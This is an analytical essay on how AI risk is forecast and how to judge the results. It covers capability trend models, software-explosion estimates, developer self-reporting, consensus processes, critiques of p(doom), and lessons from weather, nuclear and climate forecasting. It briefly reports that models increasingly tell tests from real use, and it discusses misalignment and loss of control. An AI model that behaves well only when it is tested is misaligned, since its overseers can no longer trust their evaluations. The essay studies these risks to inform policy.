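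The International AI Safety Report had used the same measure, with the seven-month trend and the 80% success rate, to project that AI would complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. It covered evidence up to December 2025. The UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months and expected AI to handle tasks lasting days or weeks "soon". Bengio helped to write or lead all three assessments, yet their projections differed, which shows how much the choice of trend can change a projection. Because of his involvement, the assessments' agreement on other points should not count as three independent opinions.

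Chan and colleagues give more detail on how fast an explosion might be. They assume that AI does all the research and ask which of two effects is stronger. Better software provides more or better AI researchers, but each further improvement may be harder to find. If A is the quality of the software, it grows at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

The constant c sets the initial speed, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

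Studies of past progress in three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the studies gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

Under the same equation, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months. titotal had criticised the AI 2027 model for a less extreme version of this curve. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their equation breaks down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware speed is limited.

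The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The authors say this in the main text but give the 90% ranges only in an endnote: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend below 1. If r were 0.9 with the same β, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the one before, and there would be no explosion. The authors add that past estimates may be too high, because computing power was growing rapidly at the same time and may account for some of the progress attributed to software. Other omissions could make them too low. Computing power could also limit progress directly. The available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

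The evidence therefore supports "could" but not "probably". Better estimates of r and data on how much computing power useful experiments need would help most in estimating a probability. The paper calls on governments to obtain this kind of information from the companies.

### What developers reveal about their own systems

AI companies have a financial interest in the conclusions of such assessments and hold much of the evidence. The joint paper relies on an Anthropic report, co-written by Clark, that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. The paper also cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings. OpenAI and Google described their use of AI but gave no comparable percentages.

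None of this shows that the figures are wrong. The company employees who signed the paper asked governments to impose reporting duties on their employers, which a purely self-interested author would be unlikely to do. But claims that AI will soon be extremely powerful can attract investors, so outsiders have good reason to want the data.

Developers publish their own judgements of risk in system cards, which describe tests of a new model, and in broader risk reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 from April.

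Such judgements can be hard to check. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that in 2025, after pre-release testing, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies then added safeguards and released the models.

The decision to release depends on at least three judgements: how much the model would help a novice, how far the safeguards reduce that help, and how likely the novice would then be to succeed. "Could not rule out" addresses only the first, and is so vague that it is compatible with either a 1% or a 60% chance of meaningful help. Bengio and colleagues address the third when they say that it remains difficult to assess how much the need for materials and equipment still holds attackers back. Readers of the companies' conclusion therefore can't calculate the remaining risk or tell how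 much the safeguards changed it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence private, since detailed results could help an attacker, but they also have commercial reasons. The UN panel found that developers largely design the methods used to evaluate their own systems. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that, without standard independent assessments, confidence in safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

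Outsiders face a similar problem when a company concludes that there is a "low" risk from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. The company reports that the model passed its tests, which never flag a safe model as dangerous. The chance that this model is dangerous then falls to 2.4% if the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, but only to 13% if they catch 40%. Reviewers who know that the model passed but haven't seen the evidence about how well the tests work can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

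Even the company that developed a model may not know how it will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Giving outsiders the same test results would not solve this problem, although they might design better tests or notice mistakes the company missed.

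Outside reviewers have gained some access. METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. But a review after an incident comes too late to inform the decision to run or release the system. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluations before a company uses a system internally, or place auditors inside companies, as US nuclear regulators do at power plants.

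In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both promises are voluntary, and their value to forecasters will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish. An evaluator who can inspect everything but needs the company's permission to publish could help the company avoid mistakes while leaving everyone else's forecasts unchanged. Even a short public statement of whether the evaluator agreed with the company's judgement, and what evidence was missing, would be more useful to outsiders than another unsupported rating of "low" risk.

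### A consensus process at NeurIPS

The International AI Safety Report brings together existing evidence, which is different from helping scientists reach agreement. Writing before the UN created its panel, Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that there was no established process for reaching such agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, take on this role. The conference is prestigious and already attracts researchers from many branches of AI.

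He suggests three pilot projects. A working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey scientists' opinions. The conference would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey its members before and after.

Bommasani's first topics are much narrower than the probability of catastrophe. They include which tests of AI systems are trustworthy enough for laws to rely on and how to decide which systems a law should cover. A US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but some researchers consider compute a poor measure of risk and others would combine it with test results. Scientists could agree on the strengths and weaknesses of each measure even if they disagreed about how strict the law should be.

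He considers two objections. Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on the subject. Others think AI researchers are too divided to agree. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that opponents can often agree on how to reduce uncertainty even when they can't agree on the answer. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk supports this last point only in part, because its participants agreed on questions worth watching but expected the answers to change few minds.

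Speed is a more serious problem. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years. Even if METR's time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would double about ten times between reports. An annual conference could move faster, and the UN panel took only about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face incident. But shorter deadlines leave less time for the long discussions that Bommasani admires in the IPCC.

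A search for consensus can also hide the views that matter most for extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC focuses on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and may therefore play down more extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about those extreme outcomes. If 90 researchers put a risk at 0.1% and ten put it at 20%, a statement that most experts consider the risk very small would be true but leave out the ten. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, models or values.

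The sponsors of a consensus process may also influence its results. NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, whose employees are prominent among its attendees and leaders. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules, as it does in peer review. That comparison is too optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand one paper to somebody else, while nearly every employee of an AI company has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

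Moving the process to a public body does not remove the problem. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN panel's supposedly scientific questions, such as how countries should attract investment in AI, are political, and that its claims to independence need more support. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report shows how difficult this is becoming, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

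The surveys in Bommasani's proposal may be more useful to forecasters than the consensus. If NeurIPS published each person's answers and reasons alongside their employer and funding, readers could see the minority's views and check whether people paid by AI companies judged the risks differently from everyone else.

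## Why no common method has formed

Forecasters of AI risk use surveys, chains of premises, trend models and simulated attacks, but they have no agreed way to choose among these methods or combine their results. The most radical explanation is that no sound method exists, at least for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they think newer estimates are no more rigorous.

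Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in public policy, but not in academic work or private decisions. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly deprives everyone who would have used them, so it owes those people reasons they could accept, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and find that none of them works for extinction.

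### The case against any number

Induction estimates a probability from how often similar things have happened. A car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was.

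Deduction works from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroid impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe occur, even though nobody has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some models are based on the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. That is much shakier than any assumption in the asteroid calculation, and these models don't cover loss of control.

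That leaves subjective judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI. They also argue that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

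Their conclusion that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration in practice is too strong, because it depends on asking mostly about common events. Suppose organisers ask 300 independent questions about very rare events, and a forecaster answers 1% every time. If her forecasts are right, about three of the events will happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. If none does, she is probably exaggerating. Organisers could run such a test, but they would still have to assume that her habits with other rare events apply to AI.

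Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. They add that unsure forecasters have an incentive to choose a number near the top of their range, because anyone who gives almost no chance to something that then happens gets a very bad logarithmic score.

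This last incentive isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is about 3.4%, which is the fair price for a bet on the catastrophe. If a scoring rule leads her to report 3.4%, she is reporting the right answer.

The essay sets aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to pass a law, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

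### What forecasters reply

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts. Politicians who hold a hearing on extinction assume the risk is large enough to deserve one, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates give them something to disagree with, even if the experts and the superforecasters are both wrong.

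Karger compares this with surveys of economists' expectations for inflation, which have run since the 1960s. The comparison is too favorable to AI forecasts, because economists can soon check theirs against actual inflation. But he also says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that a policymaker will find it easier to rely on an analyst's account of how something might happen than on a "black box number".

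Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that the alternative to numbers is vague language. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which readers could take to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. But people can misread numbers as easily as words, as Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample shows. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%, a number that many experts would find terrifying.

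Hickman also points out that governments have to think about nuclear escalation, which hardly has a reference class either, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons. She thinks changes in a forecast can be informative even if its level is doubtful. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This shows well what forecasters can add to conflicting news reports, but these forecasters could watch troops gathering on a border and knew what an invasion would look like. A forecaster of AI catastrophe may not recognise the equivalent signs.

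One of Hickman's examples shows another advantage of numbers, apparently by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her forecast to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her starting figure. Readers can catch this mistake only because the sceptic gave numbers instead of saying that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her.

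Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast too when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. A reader commenting on the essay argued similarly that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to be worth having if it is high too.

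The critics have the better argument about whether these forecasts should carry authority. Nobody has shown why the public should accept the tournament experts' forecast of extinction over the superforecasters' much lower one, so a government that banned open models because of either forecast would struggle to justify the ban. But the forecasters are more persuasive about the value of numbers in discussion, where people can use them to check one another's reasoning and find where they disagree. A shared method could be worth having for that purpose even if nobody should treat its output as a measurement.

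### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts think the problem lies in asking for a single probability. Lohn (2026) proposes two numbers instead, called belief and plausibility, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The two numbers come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that separates randomness from ignorance.

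He gives the example of predicting the next roll of a six-sided die when you have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others.

- Your belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of only one side that has one.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only the two blank sides are ruled out.
- A reasonable estimate of its probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

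The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance. If you turned the die over and found one more star and two blanks, then belief, plausibility and probability would all be 2/6.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% into three parts: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

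probability = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Lohn uses these formulas to show that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, whose initial forecasts differed 250-fold, could have had the same belief in a catastrophe:

| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
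| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

If the participants thought this way, they would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how much is known against it. More arguments that AI is dangerous wouldn't address that disagreement, and the two sides would do better to examine the sceptics' reasons for confidence. Lohn doesn't claim that the participants did think this way, since nobody asked them. He notes that the concerned group was persuaded by the argument that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, so their belief was probably higher than the sceptics'.

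To find out, he suggests that policymakers ask experts two questions in addition to the probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Any survey of AI experts could include both with little extra effort.

The method is less convincing as a way to calculate risk. In the table, the concerned expert's 25% depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the evidence against fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, a difference no expert could reliably judge, the probability would double to 50%.

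Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Lohn gives the example of two experts with independent evidence who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on how the analyst treats contradictions between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance.

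| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is a serious shortcoming. Neither rule suits experts who have read the same papers, as most AI experts have, so he recommends a method closer to averaging for them. He also concedes that stated beliefs may be no more accurate than stated probabilities, because both are attempts to quantify something unknowable. His main aim is to communicate risk better.

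Belief and plausibility would therefore help experts explain themselves more than they would help a government decide what to do. A range from 0.05% to 99.85% is compatible with almost any policy. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures might lead governments to act more aggressively, but a figure near 100% may mean only that nobody has found evidence against a catastrophe. Forecasters would still need a single probability to calculate a Brier score.

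### Other explanations

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction, they don't explain why researchers lack a common method for smaller harms such as cyberattacks, which have precedents and data. Several other explanations are possible, but some explain why forecasters disagree about the numbers better than why they use different methods.

The most obvious reason is that no AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't discard the methods that predict catastrophes badly. Smaller incidents are an imperfect substitute. Past deaths from terrorism provide a trend to extrapolate from, but titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that AI has caused too few deaths for that. Even if there were a trend, it would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

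Data on cyberattacks may get worse. SaferAI's models compare attacks with and without AI, and Jackson and colleagues warn that clean examples of attacks without AI will become harder to find as criminals use AI routinely. But the absence of outcomes can't fully explain why the field has no common method. Forecasters could agree on definitions, inputs and a way of combining estimates without waiting for a catastrophe, as nuclear engineers did when they had very few serious accidents to learn from.

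Outdated benchmarks are a problem mainly for forecasting models that use them as inputs. MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the 2022 tournament, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the test soon stopped distinguishing between leading systems. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years, and that some results are suspect even before then. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

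Once real systems solve every task in a benchmark, a SaferAI model based on it produces the same result for every later system until experts make new estimates from a harder test. Getting those estimates is the most laborious step in SaferAI's method, so the models take a lot of work to maintain. But this doesn't explain why Carlsmith's reviewers differed so much, since their largest disagreements were about premises that no benchmark measures.

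Starting assumptions explain more of that disagreement. Suppose two people put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%, and both accept that a new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 71% and the second to about 1%. They agree about the evidence, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To move the second person to 50%, a finding would have to be about a thousand times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and nobody expects a single observation to be that decisive.

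Trend models have the same weakness. According to Sarma and colleagues, critics of Cotra's model observed that its calculations may not persuade people with different views on how much of the brain's activity matters for intelligence. This explains why there is no common answer, but not why there is no common method, since two people can use the same method with different inputs, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

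Differences between disciplines affect the choice of method more directly. Jackson and colleagues count five research traditions that contribute to AI risk modelling, and these disagree on what a finished analysis looks like. Safety engineers list the ways a system can fail and calculate a probability for each. Researchers who study AI catastrophes have mostly written scenarios without probabilities. Arms control specialists are used to treaties that ban certain weapons outright, so they may see no need for a probability. Forecasting adds another divide, between AI researchers, who understand the technology, and superforecasters, who have better forecasting records. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group deserves.

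These differences are a persuasive explanation for why the field has no shared method, but researchers can overcome them. The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop included people from several of these traditions, and they found some common ground but left a long list of modelling questions open.

The field is also very small. Sarma and colleagues found most of the influential work in blog posts, online forums and reports by research organisations, outside the journals where other academics might test it. Open Philanthropy has backed much of it, including Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports and the adversarial collaboration. A funder with different priorities might have supported different methods, though the shared backing doesn't make the work wrong. One determined outsider, titotal, found errors in the *AI 2027* model. More people doing this would probably help sooner than any theoretical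 advance, but they couldn't supply the missing outcomes needed to test the forecasts.

Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals became a target for the industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of catastrophe could instead help prevent the catastrophe. If governments respond to a well-founded 10% forecast with precautions that cut the risk to 2%, then most likely no catastrophe happens and the forecaster looks alarmist.

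Forecasts of AI risk can influence the outcomes they predict, which makes them harder to score, but this is the weakest explanation for the lack of a common method. Inflation forecasts also influence inflation, and economists deal with this by stating what they assume about interest rates. AI forecasters can do the same by giving separate probabilities for different policies, and some already do.

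Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting may be in what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state. Researchers in such a field don't agree on what counts as evidence, which questions to ask or how to interpret what they see. More data may not settle their disputes, which might instead require a new way of framing the subject.

The adversarial collaboration is some evidence for this view, since its participants disagreed about whether very rapid economic growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Researchers with a shared theory would at least agree on the direction of the effect. The field has more common ground on AI progress, where even critics of METR's time horizons argue about the same graph. Kuhn's description therefore fits the debate over harm better than the debate over capabilities.

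The comparison is only a suggestion, in a report that language models largely drafted. The researchers corrected invented references and overconfident claims, but they apparently missed a confusion in this passage, which later uses the term "Kuhnian crisis". For Kuhn, a crisis happens when scientists are losing faith in their field's existing paradigm.

### Three fields that formed common methods

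Weather forecasters agree on how to judge a forecast because they find out almost at once whether it was right. Weather services get this feedback every day in thousands of places and use it to decide how much weight to give each model in a combined forecast. Jackson and colleagues report that these combined forecasts are well calibrated and have narrower ranges than a simple collection of the models' outputs.

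Forecasters of AI risk lack this rapid, repeated feedback. The LEAP experts were far from certain that even a disaster killing 50 people would happen by 2050, so forecasters might wait 25 years for a single result. They get much faster feedback on AI capabilities and everyday cybercrime, so the weather forecasters' approach is more realistic for those subjects.

Nuclear safety is a more encouraging example because engineers agreed on a method without such feedback. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which according to Jackson and colleagues was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The analysts broke an accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, then estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities.

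The study was poorly received at first. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that it greatly understated the uncertainty and that its reasoning was hard to follow. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it considered the method sound. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, equipment faults and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had drawn attention to accidents of this general kind, and interest in the method revived. By the 1990s the commission was encouraging its use throughout nuclear regulation.

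The commission adopted a method whose estimate of total risk had never been confirmed. The method was still useful for finding a plant's weakest points, and critics could examine each step separately. It worked because operators can count the failures of a reactor's parts, and engineers can list most of the ways those failures can combine to cause an accident.

AI developers can do neither, and a language model has no equivalent of a pump with a known failure rate. The commission could also ask every plant for the same kind of analysis. European regulators have some of that power over AI developers, but their code does not prescribe a method.

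Climate scientists can't wait for outcomes either, since many of their projections run to 2100. Since 1995, research groups around the world have instead compared their models by running them on the same standard experiments, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and publishing the results in a common format. In the most recent completed round, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide still ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. But because every model had received the same inputs, the differences had to come from the models themselves, and researchers could trace much of the spread to how the models represent clouds.

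AI forecasters have no shared runs, and parts of the climate scientists' approach would be hard for them to copy. Climate models all build on the physics of heat and moving fluids, while no accepted equations describe how a society responds to advanced AI. Climate scientists can also compare each policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that AI has such a baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, so nobody expects a future without safety work.

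Still, this condition would be the easiest for AI forecasters to create. The modellers at the AI Futures Project and METR could agree on a path for computing power and a starting level of automation, run their models on both, and publish the resulting dates. If the dates differed by ten years, those inputs could not be the cause. Risk modellers could do the same with a standard attacker, a standard target and one AI system. Sarma and colleagues think that AI forecasting resembles climate projection in its early days, which suggests that forecasters could start without a shared theory.

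### Whether one method would be better

Regulators have good reason to want a single method. Suppose one company reports a 0.1% annual risk of a major disaster from its system and another reports 2%. The second system may be more dangerous, or the second company may have modelled twenty times as many scenarios. Unless both companies follow the same procedure, a regulator can't tell which explanation is right, and may judge the more careful company to be the riskier one.

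A compulsory method would give every developer the same blind spots. Companies could also learn to produce low risk estimates without reducing the risk, as they have learned to raise benchmark scores. Jackson and colleagues point out that different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs an upper bound on the risk, whereas a company choosing between two safeguards only needs a model that ranks them correctly.

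Sarma and colleagues argue that the field relies on too few methods and people, and they want economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join it. They also want officials to use forecasts mainly to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is possible and would have enormous consequences. Governments could prepare for several AI futures in the same way.

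Some preparations are useful in nearly all of these futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Others make sense only if powerful AI arrives soon, and for these Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance what evidence would prompt a review. One example is AI automating more than half of AI research. That is about twice the share Anthropic reported for its own work in August 2026, although the company may define automation differently. Sarma and colleagues don't want such evidence to trigger a policy automatically, since AI systems have already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without much changing in government.

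Scenarios can also cover things that an accurate number leaves out. Harford recounts how planners at a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate, but the planners had given little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. A government could make the same mistake if it knew the exact year AI would match human researchers but hadn't considered who would control the systems.

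Scenario planners still need probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how to divide a limited budget among them. Sarma and colleagues recognise that someone can defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a terrible but unlikely outcome. A finance ministry choosing between protecting power stations from AI-assisted hackers and preparing for a loss of control over AI will want at least a rough estimate of which threat is more likely.

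Regulators could get much of the comparability they need without imposing a single method. They could require every developer to report results for a few standard scenarios, using the same definition of harm and the same assumptions about attackers, and let each choose its own model for the rest of its assessment. If two companies then reported 0.1% and 2% for the same scenario, the regulator would know that the difference didn't come from the number of scenarios, and could ask each company to assess the other's system with its own model.
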